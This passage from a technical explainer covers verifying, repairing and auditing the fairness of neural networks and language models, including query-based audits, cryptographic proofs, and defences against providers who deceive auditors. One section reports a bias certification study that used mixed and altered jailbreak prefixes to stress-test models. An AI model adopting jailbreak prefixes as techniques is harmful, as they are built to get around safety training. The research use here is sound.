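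The example also shows why ProF uses symbolic bounds in the second step. A plain box around the two applicants' features includes the combination h₁ = 6.1 and h₂ = 1.0, which neither applicant has. To reject every point in that box, the program would have to lower the weight further, below 0.164.

#### What the repairs achieved

Ma and colleagues repaired networks for nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using 100 randomly chosen training records each time. The table compares the average share of people treated unfairly for ProF and for GRFT, the best earlier method in the tests.

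| | Before repair | ProF | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 chosen people | 9.22% | 0% | 2.78% |
| Everyone in the dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% | 3.02% |
| 100,000 random records | 4.79% | 0.33% | 1.31% |
| Accuracy | 79.13% | 76.86% | 75.81% |

Only the 0% in the first row is proven. On the full datasets, ProF reduced unfair treatment by 95.93%, compared with 71.44% for GRFT. On the random records, which represent the whole input space, the reductions were 93.16% and 72.67%. These results suggest that the repairs usually carry over to other people, but the figures for the random records are estimates from a sample, and proving anything about the whole domain would require another verifier run.

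Four fairness testing tools that search for violations, instead of sampling at random, found 84–95% fewer of them on average after ProF's repairs. The results varied, though, and for race on the Adult dataset, one tool still found 74% as many violations as before.

ProF took an average of 18 seconds per repair and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. On German credit, both repaired networks showed no unfair treatment on any of the three measures. But both were 69.67% accurate, about what they would achieve by approving everybody, so they may have stopped distinguishing between applicants.

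For dependency fairness alone, giving every applicant the same value for the protected attribute is simpler than using ProF. ProF is more useful when similar people can also differ in other ways. When Ma and colleagues allowed, for instance, a difference of one working hour per week, ProF still reduced unfair treatment by about 92% on both the datasets and the random records.

### Training for fairness from the start

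A developer who has not yet trained a network can build fairness into the training. The method by Zhang and Sun starts with a network that Fairify has proved fair and tries to keep it fair while it learns. It does this through randomised response, a technique that survey researchers developed to protect people who answer sensitive questions. Each time the training uses a person's record, it keeps the true value of the protected attribute with probability

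p = e^γ / (e^γ + m − 1),

where m is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with another value at random. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the changes to the weights that would make the network depend on the attribute cancel out on average.

If the two sexes are coded as −1 and +1, a coin flip achieves this, with γ = 0 and p = 0.5. The training data then no longer record anyone's actual sex, which is close to withholding the attribute. Other attributes can still act as proxies for it.

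Zhang and Sun describe the trained networks as provably fair, but their central theorem shows only that each update is *expected* to preserve fairness. Individual updates can deviate from the average, although larger samples make big deviations less likely. Fairify verified the networks only before training. To prove that the finished network is fair, a developer would still have to run a verifier on it.

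Certified training, by contrast, uses a verifier's bounds during training. LCIFR learns an internal representation that places similar people close together, then certifies that the network treats people near a given individual alike. U-DIF adds an approximate fairness constraint to training and gives a guarantee for populations close to the one in the data. Zhang and Sun compared LCIFR and U-DIF with their own method and with the mixed-integer approach of Benussi and colleagues. The table shows their results, averaged over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with fairness measured by dependency fairness.

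| Training method | Guarantee | Test cases treated fairly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 81% | 80.8% |
| LCIFR | Around given individuals | 94% | 79.9% |
| U-DIF | For populations close to the data | 99% | 76.2% |
| Benussi and colleagues | Limit on the largest change in output | 94% | 75.3% |
| Randomised response | Whole domain, on average | 100% | 80.2% |

Randomised response lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but by nearly five points on Compas. LCIFR did much worse on the law school data than it did on average, treating only 51% of the people in the test set fairly. It also took about four times as long as randomised response to train on Adult.

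In *SMiLE*, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) change a network's architecture to obtain a proof for the finished network. A large network computes the features, while two much simpler networks compute a lower and an upper limit for each feature. If a feature falls outside its limits, the network moves it to the nearer limit. A linear last layer then produces the score. The verifier can ignore the large network because the features that reach the last layer always lie within the simple networks' limits.

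During training, a solver searches for pairs of people that violate the property, and a penalty is added for each violation it finds. After the main training, the search and correction continue until the solver proves that no violation is left. In tests on Compas, law school and crime data, with race as the protected attribute, the solver reached this proof for every network. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones and more accurate than those trained with CertiFair. Accuracy can fall further for other properties. In a test of robustness on handwritten digits, average accuracy fell from 99.6% to 98.8% under the mildest requirement and to 95.9% under the strictest.

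SMiLE limits how much race can change the score, but the decision can still change. On Compas, the strictest limit was 0.2, measured before the sigmoid turns scores into probabilities. Race can then change the decision only for people whose predicted probability is between about 45% and 55%. A developer could send these cases to a human reviewer and let the network decide the rest. Francobaldi and colleagues use a similar rule to detect possible attacks on image classifiers. It takes almost no extra time because it only compares each score with a fixed threshold.

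## Auditing a deployed model through queries

An auditor who can only submit records and see the decisions can find counterexample pairs and estimate each group's hiring rate, with a margin of error known beforehand. The same methods work on a network with two hidden units and on a large language model, if the system handles an auditor's query like any other application.

### Estimating group rates

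To check demographic parity, the auditor follows four steps:

1. Draw records at random from the applicants for one position, separately for each group.
2. Submit each record and note the decision.
3. Divide the number of favourable decisions in each group by the number of queries.
4. Calculate the margin of error and report it with the estimates.

The margin of error covers only random variation in sampling. If the auditor samples a vendor's demonstration data instead of real applicants, the estimates can be far off no matter how many queries the auditor makes.

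Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin without any assumption about the network. If r is a group's true hiring rate and r̂ is the rate among n random queries, then

P(|r̂ − r| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Suppose the auditor wants both rates to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. Either estimate could be wrong, so each may use up half of the permitted 5%. Setting the right-hand side to 0.025 and solving for n gives

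n = ln(2/0.025) / (2 × 0.02²) = 4.38/0.0008 ≈ 5,500

queries per group. The two errors may point in opposite directions, so the auditor knows the gap between the rates to within 0.04. Halving the margins would take four times as many queries. If only one applicant in ten is a woman, an auditor who sampled from the whole pool would need about 55,000 queries to include 5,500 women, so it is better to sample each group separately.

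An auditor who needs only the difference between the rates can apply the inequality to it directly. About 2,300 queries per group then give the same margin of 0.04.

An auditor needs far more queries when the parity ratio is close to the threshold. Suppose the estimates match the hiring network's true rates, 93.3% for women and 73.3% for men. With margins of 0.02, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.82, so the auditor could not tell whether the network passes at 0.8. To find out, the auditor would have to shrink the margins to about 0.007, which takes about 40,000 queries per group.

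### VeriFair and sampling until the answer is clear

The auditor cannot know in advance how close the ratio is to the threshold, so cannot know how many queries to plan. Sampling until the result looks clear can raise the chance of error above the 5% allowed by Hoeffding's inequality, because that 5% applies to one check at a fixed sample size, and every extra check is another opportunity for a misleading result.

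VeriFair, the tool from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, solves this with an adaptive inequality, whose margin is valid whenever the auditor decides to stop:

ε = √[(0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) ln(24/δ)) / n],

where δ is the permitted chance of error for one group's rate. After each new sample, VeriFair updates the estimates and works out the lowest and highest parity ratios that the margins allow. It stops when both are on the same side of the threshold. The freedom to stop at any time has a price. With δ = 0.025, the margin after 5,500 queries is 0.034 instead of 0.02, and getting it down to 0.02 takes about 16,500.

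VeriFair reports that the network is fair "with probability 1 − Δ", where Δ is the total permitted chance of error. The probability refers to the random sampling: if many auditors ran VeriFair on the same network, at most a share Δ of them would get the wrong answer. The network itself either meets the fairness threshold or does not, and 1 − Δ is not the share of applicants who get fair treatment.

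Unlike a proof, VeriFair's answer has some chance of being wrong. With Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, that chance is at most one in ten billion per run, which is surely smaller than the chance of a bug in a conventional verifier.

Such a small Δ is practical because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. One test used a network that recognises sketches of dogs and a second network that generates the sketches, with 16 million weights between them. The aim was to check whether the first network recognised dogs drawn by people outside the United States at least 0.85 times as often as dogs drawn by Americans. VeriFair established that it did not, using 14,000 samples and five minutes with Δ = 10⁻⁵, and 28,000 samples and ten minutes with Δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

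The distance to the threshold matters much more. The true ratio in that test was about 0.59. When the developers lowered the required ratio to 0.60, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 0.59 it had not finished after 96. If the true ratio equals the threshold exactly, sampling can never determine whether the model meets the requirement. On FairSquare's 39 small problems, the number of samples ranged from under 5,000 to over 520,000. VeriFair finished each problem within 200 seconds, while FairSquare exceeded its 15-minute limit on four.

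### Paired testing

Testing a system on pairs of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute shows whether it uses that attribute itself, which hiring rates do not show. If a share p of all pairs violates dependency fairness, the chance that n random pairs include no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.003, that chance is about 5%. An auditor who sees no violation in 1,000 random pairs can therefore state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n pairs with no violation is 3/n.

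For an employer with 200,000 applications a year, 0.3% is 600 people, and they may all belong to the same small group. Suppose a system discriminates by sex against every applicant who has returned to work after a long illness, and one applicant in a thousand has done so. A test of 1,000 random pairs would have a 37% chance of including none of them. An auditor who drew all 1,000 pairs from this group would almost certainly find the discrimination, but would first have to think of testing the group.

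Some systems have no field for the protected attribute. A tool that reads CVs may infer sex from a first name, so the auditor has to change the name. Names can also suggest age or social class, so a difference in the decisions may have more than one explanation.

#### Guided test generators

Random testing uses most of its queries on people whom the system treats fairly. Guided generators concentrate on records where a violation is more likely. In the hiring network, one in five random pairs is a violation, compared with nearly half of the pairs that differ from a known violation by one interview point or one year of experience (8 of 18 cases, counting each neighbour once per violation). The table lists the main generators that Huang and colleagues review.

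| Tool | How it chooses records | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| THEMIS | At random | Inputs and outputs |
| AEQUITAS | At random, then near the violations it has found | Inputs and outputs |
| SymbGen | With a solver, guided by simple local explanations of the decisions | Inputs and outputs |
| ADF | By following gradients towards likely violations | Gradients |
| EIDIG | Like ADF, but with momentum and fewer gradient calculations | Gradients |
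| NeuronFair | By examining how hidden units respond | Internal values of the network |

An auditor who sees only decisions can use the first three. ADF and EIDIG use more information, but their searches can stall where the gradients are close to zero or where no small change looks like an improvement. NeuronFair uses hidden units to try to avoid this.

A guided search is good at finding violations but is a poor way to measure how common they are, because the pairs it tests are not a random sample. If half of those pairs are violations, that proportion reflects how the search selected them. If none are, the 3/n rule does not apply.

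### Choosing queries that narrow the answer

Random sampling also doesn't use what the auditor knows about the kind of model being audited. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced methods that use this knowledge to estimate demographic parity with fewer queries. The auditor tracks the version space, which is the set of all models of the known kind that would give the same answers to the queries so far. Each of these models has a gap between the groups' hiring rates. The difference between the largest and smallest gaps is the remaining uncertainty, and the auditor picks queries that reduce it.

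Suppose an auditor of the hiring network knows that raising an applicant's interview score never turns a hire into a rejection, and that adding experience never turns a rejection into a hire. If the network hires a man with an interview score of 3 and five years of experience, it must hire all 18 men with scores of 3 or more. Three more queries determine the outcomes for the other 12 men. The network hires a man with a score of 2 and three years of experience, but rejects one with a score of 2 and four years and one with a score of 1 and no experience. Another three queries determine the outcomes for the women. Seven queries can thus establish the exact hiring rates of 28/30 for women and 22/30 for men, although an auditor would normally need a few more to find the right seven.

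These answers also limit which models the company can install later. A company could pass an audit and then switch to a more profitable but less fair model. The auditor can repeat the old queries, so the replacement has to give the same answers. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate remains accurate for every such replacement. The seven answers meet this standard because any model of the known kind that gives them has the same hiring rates. A random sample may give an accurate estimate for the current model, but a replacement could match it on the sample and treat everyone else differently.

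How much choosing queries well reduces the number needed depends on the kind of model. For linear classifiers with d attributes that follow a Gaussian distribution within each group, Yan and Zhang proved that the number of queries needed grows roughly with the smaller of d and 1/ε². With a margin ε of 0.02, 1/ε² is 2,500, so auditing a model with 20 attributes could take far fewer queries if they are chosen well. In general, though, even approximating the minimum number of queries is computationally intractable. Yan and Zhang's practical alternative comes reasonably close to the optimum but has to fit new models repeatedly.

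### When no strategy beats random sampling

Suppose the auditor cannot rule out any model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing queries gives a better manipulation-proof guarantee than random sampling. When every combination of answers is possible, the answer for one applicant reveals nothing about the next. The remaining uncertainty about the gap is

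2 − (share of women queried + share of men queried).

The uncertainty starts at 2 because the gap can be anything from −1 to 1. In the hiring example, the seven queries covered three women and four men. Without the assumptions about interview scores and experience, they leave an uncertainty of 2 − 3/30 − 4/30 = 1.77. Querying half of each group would still leave an uncertainty of 1. The uncertainty depends only on how many people the auditor queries in each group, so the auditor may as well choose those people at random.

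Despite this result, a random sample of 5,500 per group still measures the current model's rates to within 0.02. It does not guarantee the rates of a model that the company installs later. Yan and Zhang proved a related but weaker limit for auditing the current model. With very flexible models, there are always some cases in which an auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, about as many as random sampling takes.

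Godinot and colleagues tested how far the problem extends to ordinary models by auditing a random 10% of each dataset. On the Adult data, linear models and simple neural networks left a company little room to manipulate the audit. The most flexible models left an uncertainty of almost 2, nearly the whole possible range. On the small student dataset, even simple models could fit the data well enough to be hard to audit.

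Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage an unrestricted company can always do. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the existing gap, B the number of queries and s the size of the larger group. However the auditor chooses the queries, the company can increase the gap by at least

(N − B)/s.

In the hiring network, the gap widens if the company rejects any of the 22 men it now hires or hires either of the two women it now rejects, so N = 24. After 12 queries, the company can still raise the gap by at least 12/30 = 0.4, from 0.2 to at least 0.6. The audit is not safe even after 24 queries, when the formula reaches zero, because if the auditor used all 24 queries on those people, the company could reverse the gap by rejecting the 28 other women and hiring the eight other men.

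Verma and colleagues also tried concentrating queries on people near the decision boundary. For real logistic regression models and neural networks, this left less room for manipulation than random sampling. This result does not contradict the theorem by Godinot and colleagues, because real models cannot fit every possible set of answers. Larger audits also reduced the room for manipulation, but none eliminated it.

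### BAFA and language models

Language models are among the most flexible models, so an auditor can save queries only by making assumptions about how they behave. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann et al., 2026) does this with surrogates, small models that stand in for the language model. Its tool, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), measures whether a language model ranks texts equally well for two groups, using the AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In hate speech detection, it is the probability that a hateful comment scores higher than a harmless one. The fairness gap is the AUC for one group minus the AUC for the other.

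BAFA starts with a small sample of texts, balanced across groups, and asks the language model to score them. It then repeats three steps:

1. Train two surrogates to reproduce all the scores so far to within a set tolerance. One surrogate makes the fairness gap as large as it can, and the other makes it as small as it can.
2. Take the two gaps as the upper and lower ends of an interval, and stop if the interval is narrow enough.
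3. Otherwise, find the texts on which the surrogates disagree most, and ask the language model to score those next.

The surrogates are versions of BERT, a language model from 2018 that is small enough for an independent auditor to train. Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate speech detector that they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to guess people's occupations from short biographies. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target. Stratified sampling draws texts at random within each group.

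| Audit | Target error | Stratified sampling | Surrogates with stratified sampling | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Hate speech | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

At best, BAFA reduces the number of queries 41-fold, from 5,956 to 144. Most of the reduction comes from the surrogates, which lower the number to 457 even with randomly chosen texts. Choosing the texts cleverly lowers it by another factor of three.

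The hate speech test suited BAFA well, because the detector was itself a version of BERT. The biographies are a more realistic test, and on them BAFA needed about a fifth as many queries at the stricter target. The looser target of 0.05 means little for the biographies, because the true gaps were only 0.02 to 0.045 and an auditor could meet it by guessing zero without making any queries. BAFA was also less accurate than random sampling for the first 100 or so queries.

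The query counts also make the method look more efficient than it would be in practice, because Hartmann and colleagues knew the true gap and could see when the error fell below the target. A real auditor has only the interval. On hate speech, the interval from this version of BAFA contained the true gap 95.4% of the time. On the biographies it did so less often, and Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the interval as a working estimate when the surrogate and the audited model have different designs. BAFA considers only models that BERT can imitate, which keeps the interval narrow but means it can miss the true gap.

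BAFA suits auditors who pay for each query or can make only a limited number. It needs a large pool of texts with known groups and correct labels, and its repeated training takes a lot of computation. If queries are cheap, random sampling is simpler and its margin of error does not depend on a surrogate.

Providers may want to limit queries because enough answers can let someone copy a model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes *bias probes*, which reduce this risk. Each query contains one person from every protected group, and the auditor never sees the model's prediction for any individual.

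### Bias certificates for language models

Paired testing also works on language models, but the auditor has to decide when a difference between two answers matters. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared answers to medical questions that differed only in the patient's identity. They judged that the answers should have been the same for 91% of the pairs, and found bias at an overall rate of 26% (95% interval, 20% to 31%). But the rates differed significantly between graders, and the interval for a sample does not normally include this source of error.

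Automatic judges can make systematic mistakes. According to *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), existing evaluations often treat a model as biased for acknowledging that bias exists. The study generates realistic open-ended questions and, after a human check, keeps those that bring out the most bias. Like other guided searches, this method helps compare models and find failures, but it does not measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

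*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMCert-B, a tool that puts statistical bounds on how often a model's answers are biased. The auditor specifies a distribution of prompt sets, where the prompts in each set differ only in the group they mention. LLMCert-B draws 50 sets at random, submits every prompt to the model, and runs an automatic bias detector on the answers. It then uses the number of sets without detected bias to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result. It does this with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is valid for small samples because it uses the exact probability of each possible count.

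In the main experiments, each set combined a fixed pair of prompts with a random opening text, or prefix. Some prefixes were strings of random tokens, and others mixed and altered known jailbreaks, which are instructions written to get around a model's safety training. The table shows results for 250 pairs of prompts about professions, where one prompt in each pair mentions a man and the other a woman. The intervals are averages over the 250 certificates.

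| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Interval with random prefixes | Interval with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

All five models, which are now old, look almost perfect on the plain prompts and can be told apart only on the jailbreaks. In any audit, a certificate therefore applies only to the distribution of prompts used to produce it. An employer would learn more from prompts based on its own job descriptions and CVs than from jailbreaks, because recruiters would not type jailbreaks.

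Fifty samples are also too few to reach the upper rows of the scale. If all 50 sets are free of bias, the interval runs from 93% to 100%, so no model could have scored higher than Claude did with random prefixes. Certifying a rate of at least 99% would take about 370 sets with no failures. Each certificate takes one or two minutes, so this would be practical for a few important prompts.

The interval limits how often the detector finds bias, which may differ from how often the model is biased. On the profession prompts, the detector agreed with human judges in 76% of cases, and more samples would not correct its mistakes. A refusal also counts as unbiased. Some of the good results for several models, including Claude, came from refusals, which would be of little use to an employer who needs a decision.

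A later paper, *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), presents a programming language in which a short program describes a distribution of prompts and draws independent samples from it. The language can express the LLMCert-B specifications, and changing the groups or the setting takes only small edits. The paper's new experiments concern privacy and driving advice, not fairness. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models, because conventional verifiers need the weights and lose too much precision on models that large.

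### Monitoring after deployment

An audit describes the system on the day of the queries, so its result can become outdated as applicants change and providers update their models. VeriFair can run continuously on a system's decisions about real applicants, without test queries. Its adaptive margin lets the auditor check the result after every decision. An unfair system may operate for a while, but VeriFair will eventually detect it unless the parity ratio lies exactly on the threshold.

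VeriFair can take a long time to reach a conclusion about a small employer's system. Suppose the system hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.6. To show with 95% confidence that this ratio is below 0.8, VeriFair needs the decisions on about 2,100 applicants of each sex. An employer with 100 of each per month would wait 21 months. A single check at a sample size fixed in advance would need about 710 of each, or seven months of applications, but the auditor could not stop early based on interim results.

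The calculation also assumes that all the decisions come from the same model and the same population. If the provider installs a new version every six months, this employer would have to start again each time and would never collect enough evidence. Pooling applicants from many employers would be faster, but it could hide disparities in individual jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data.

Test queries let an auditor check an update without waiting. On the day a provider announces the update, the auditor can submit 710 stored records of each sex, provided the records still resemble current applicants. For routine monitoring, the auditor can also run paired tests by resubmitting each week's applications with the sex changed and investigating every decision that differs. Hartmann and colleagues recommend repeating audits of language models after changes to a model or a content policy, and as language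 itself changes. BAFA needs a few hundred queries per audit, so it would make repeated audits cheaper where queries are the main cost.

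## Audits that do not depend on the provider's honesty

An audit by query works only if the provider gives the auditor the same answers as it gives everyone else. Otherwise, the auditor can estimate hiring rates with little sampling error and still learn nothing reliable about how the system treats applicants. Even truthful answers constrain the provider only on the records queried. Verma and colleagues give a formula for how much freedom this leaves the provider, but it assumes that the provider will treat the applicants in the audit exactly as it told the auditor it would.

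Providers sometimes respond to scrutiny by changing what auditors see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored which searches Japanese regulators ran in its public ad library and removed the scam ads those searches found, instead of screening ads systematically. An auditor can make false answers easier to detect or require a cryptographic proof that does not depend on the provider's honesty.

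### Check queries

A check query is a record for which the auditor already knows the system's usual answer. The auditor mixes k of them into an audit of n queries. If the provider has altered m of its n answers, the chance that at least one check exposes this is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where q is the probability that the provider does not recognise a check query as one.

A provider with more unfairness to hide must alter more answers. In an audit of 200 women and 200 men, each false answer changes one group's hiring rate by 0.005. If the gap between the groups is 0.01 above the permitted limit, two false answers are enough to turn a fail into a pass. If the gap is 0.2 above the limit, it takes 40. The table shows the chance of detection in both cases when the provider recognises none of the checks (q = 1).

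| Check queries | 2 of 400 answers altered | 40 of 400 answers altered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% |
| 50 | 22% | 99% |

Check queries therefore expose large falsifications well but small ones poorly. Under the formula, catching two altered answers with 95% probability takes about 600 checks, more than the whole audit contains. The provider's ability to recognize checks matters less, since spotting one in five lowers the 88% chance of detection only to 81%.

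The auditor can get the known answers by querying the provider's public service as an ordinary customer, or by asking people to label the records. Labels are less suitable for hiring because they show what the answer should be, not what the model normally gives, so even an honest provider's model may not match them. A mismatch can also occur innocently, for example if the provider installed a new model version between the two queries.

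### Hiding the audit inside a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol called R2esPIR, which prevents the provider from knowing which answers the auditor will look at. It has four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate records. Either side can propose records, and the other can ask for changes.
2. The provider runs its model on every candidate, stores the answers and sends the auditor a digest that fixes them without revealing them.
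3. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers, using private information retrieval.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups in this subset and decides whether the provider passes.

Private information retrieval lets someone read an entry in a database without the owner learning which one. It uses encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Suppose the provider has stored the hiring network's decisions on the six men with an interview score of 2 as 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. To read the fifth, the auditor sends encrypted versions of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The provider multiplies each by the corresponding decision and adds the results, which gives an encrypted 0 that only the auditor can decrypt. All six encrypted numbers look random to the provider, so it can't tell which decision the auditor wanted. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an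 ordinary audit of the same size.

A provider that wanted to deceive this audit would have to make its answers look fair across all the candidates, with some room for an unlucky sample. Let ε be the permitted gap and n_min the size of the smaller group in the audit. Godinot and colleagues prove that a gap among the candidates of at most

ε − √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)

is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ. With 200 people in each group and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.21. If the permitted gap is smaller than that, no set of answers can meet the condition, and the most the provider can do is remove the gap entirely.

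Suppose the permitted gap is 0.10 and the true gap is 0.11. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, two false answers would hide the problem, and 20 check queries would have a 10% chance of catching at least one of them. With 2,000 candidates, half of them women, the provider would have to give 110 false answers (5.5% of the total) to remove the whole gap, and 20 checks would have a 68% chance of catching at least one.

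The theorem establishes how many changes are enough to pass reliably. A provider that accepted some risk of failing might make fewer, so the 68% is not a guaranteed minimum. The chance of detection depends on the share of answers altered, so enlarging the candidate set does not by itself raise it.

#### What the experiments show

Godinot and colleagues trained decision-tree models on credit card, COMPAS and hate speech data, and assumed that each provider wanted to hide half of its gap. The detection rates below were calculated from the formulas with q = 0.8, not measured from actual attempts at deception. The candidate sets were twice the size of the audits.

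| Data and protected attribute | Smaller group's share | 20 checks: ordinary / R2esPIR | 50 checks: ordinary / R2esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas, race | 34% | 37% / 60% | 68% / 90% |
| Credit card default, gender | 40% | 9% / 17% | 20% / 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 8% | 0.6% / 1.1% | 1.5% / 2.8% |

Detection became up to about twice as likely in all seven settings tested. The published figures suggest this is because the allowance for an unlucky sample was larger than the permitted gap every time, so the provider facing R2esPIR had to remove its whole gap instead of half. The improvement therefore depends on how cautious the provider is. On the hate speech data, R2esPIR made almost no practical difference. The gap was below 0.01 and the smaller group made up only 8% of the records, so the provider could hide the gap with very few false answers. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling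 the groups more evenly.

The retrieval takes little computation. Reading one answer from a 128 KB database, enough for about a million yes-or-no decisions, took roughly a millisecond and 8 KB of communication. At that rate, 400 answers would take less than half a second, not counting the initial set-up. The provider also has to run its model on the extra candidates, but does not have to change the model.

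R2esPIR commits the provider to its answers before the auditor chooses among them. It does not prove that those answers came from the model customers use, so the auditor still needs check queries to test this.

### Proving fairness without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince others that a statement about its secret weights is true without revealing anything else about them. An honest provider can always produce a valid proof of a true statement, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement.

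The provider commits to the weights by publishing a short string, called a commitment, calculated from the weights and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the provider cannot later find different weights that match it. Without the random number, outsiders could guess the weights and check each guess against the string, which would be a real risk for a network with only eight weights, like the one in the hiring example.

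The hiring network's owner could prove a fairness statement about the committed weights, such as that everyone with an interview score of 3 or more gets the job, or that the parity ratio is at least 0.7 for a stated input distribution. The owner could not prove a ratio of at least 0.8, because the true ratio is 0.786.

The provider gives each applicant the decision and a proof that the network with the committed weights produces it for that applicant's record. If the provider had used another network that decided differently, it could not produce this proof.

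The proofs work on whole numbers, so the provider first scales and rounds the weights. Additions and multiplications take comparatively little computation to prove. The sumcheck protocol, a standard technique, can verify a sum of a million terms in about 20 rounds of questions. Comparisons such as ReLU are harder to express in this arithmetic, so many systems prove that each result appears in a public table.

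Proving that a calculation was done correctly can still take hundreds of times longer than doing it. The systems below save time by searching for an answer outside the proof and then proving only that the answer is correct.

### Certificates for individual customers

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) presents a system that gives each customer a personal certificate, which is a distance ε. Anyone whose unprotected attributes are within ε of the customer's should get the same decision as the customer, whatever their protected attributes.

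To find ε, FairProof searches region by region, where all records in a region activate the same hidden units. It starts in the region containing the customer's record and repeatedly crosses the nearest boundary until it reaches one where the decision changes. It does this for each value of the protected attribute and reports the shortest distance. To simplify the proof, FairProof measures the distance to the flat surface that contains each boundary, which can understate ε but not overstate it.

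Suppose an applicant to the hiring network has an interview score of 3 and two years of experience, and one point counts as the same distance as one year. The decision would change at a distance of 2.38 for a woman and 1.42 for a man, so ε is the smaller distance, 1.42. Every applicant within that distance of the first gets the job, including men and women with an interview score of 2 and three years of experience.

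This reasoning holds only if the decision at the starting point is the same for both sexes. The published procedure compares the distances but not the decisions. For the woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, the distances are 0.19 and 0.77, so the procedure would report 0.19 even though the network rejects her male counterpart and the correct value is 0. A customer can fix this by also asking for a proven decision on the same record with the protected attribute changed.

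FairProof is practical only for tiny networks. The networks tested had two hidden layers with at most ten hidden units in total, and each certificate took 1.2 to 4.9 minutes to prove, not counting work done in advance. For the largest network, which had 130 parameters (weights and biases), proving certificates for a thousand applicants would take about 66 hours on one processor.

PANDA, a newer system described in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), can handle much larger networks because it uses bound propagation instead of searching region by region. It is built on CROWN, the method that PV uses for group fairness. The provider runs CROWN normally and then proves that each step of the result is valid. For a ReLU unit, this means proving that the straight line used as an upper limit never falls below the ReLU graph. Checking both ends of the range is enough, because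 a graph that bends only upwards cannot rise above a line that meets it at both ends. For the women's h₂ in the hiring network, the line equals ReLU at −1 and at 1.8, so it is a valid upper limit across that range. For smooth S-shaped activation functions, PANDA needs to check at most four points.

The largest networks tested recognised handwritten digits and had 2.9 million parameters. With ReLU, a proof took 226 seconds to produce and 10 seconds to verify, whereas CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds. Zhong and colleagues also ran FairProof on a digit network with 20 units per hidden layer. After 32 minutes of preparation, four of five attempts ran for more than an hour and the fifth ran out of memory. On FairProof's own network for the Adult data, PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof took 66, but FairProof's proof was much smaller (19 KB versus 4 MB).

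PANDA proves only local robustness, so a fairness certificate would need one proof around the woman's record and another around the man's, both with the same decision. Covering a whole domain, as FairQuant does, would need two proofs for every region. At 35 seconds per proof, a thousand regions would take about 19 hours, even for a tiny network.

Rounding also weakens the guarantee. PANDA proves that its rounded calculations satisfy the required conditions, but Zhong and colleagues have not proved that meeting those conditions makes even the rounded network robust. In their tests, PANDA's limits differed from CROWN's by up to 6% on the digit networks and 13% on FairProof's network, where the rounding was coarser. Another system they mention, Azkaban, accounts for rounding rigorously but takes longer and produces larger proofs. The released version of PANDA also leaves out the zero-knowledge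 protection for simplicity, so it is not suitable for protecting a company's confidential weights.

### Certificates for groups

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) checks demographic parity on the provider's real customers in three phases.

In the certification phase, the provider commits to its model and a calibration dataset, and proves that the two groups' rates of favourable decisions in that data differ by no more than a public limit. To meet the limit, it can set a separate decision threshold for each group. If the hiring network accepted men who score above −0.05 instead of above 0, it would hire two more of them, and the gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.13. But separate thresholds can give two people with the same score different decisions, which would violate dependency fairness even if the network itself does not use the protected attribute.

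In the second phase, customers submit their records and receive decisions as usual. The customer and the provider sign what they send each other, and the customer's software sends the auditor a commitment to the record and the decision. This takes about a quarter of a second. If the records later differ, the signatures show who changed them.

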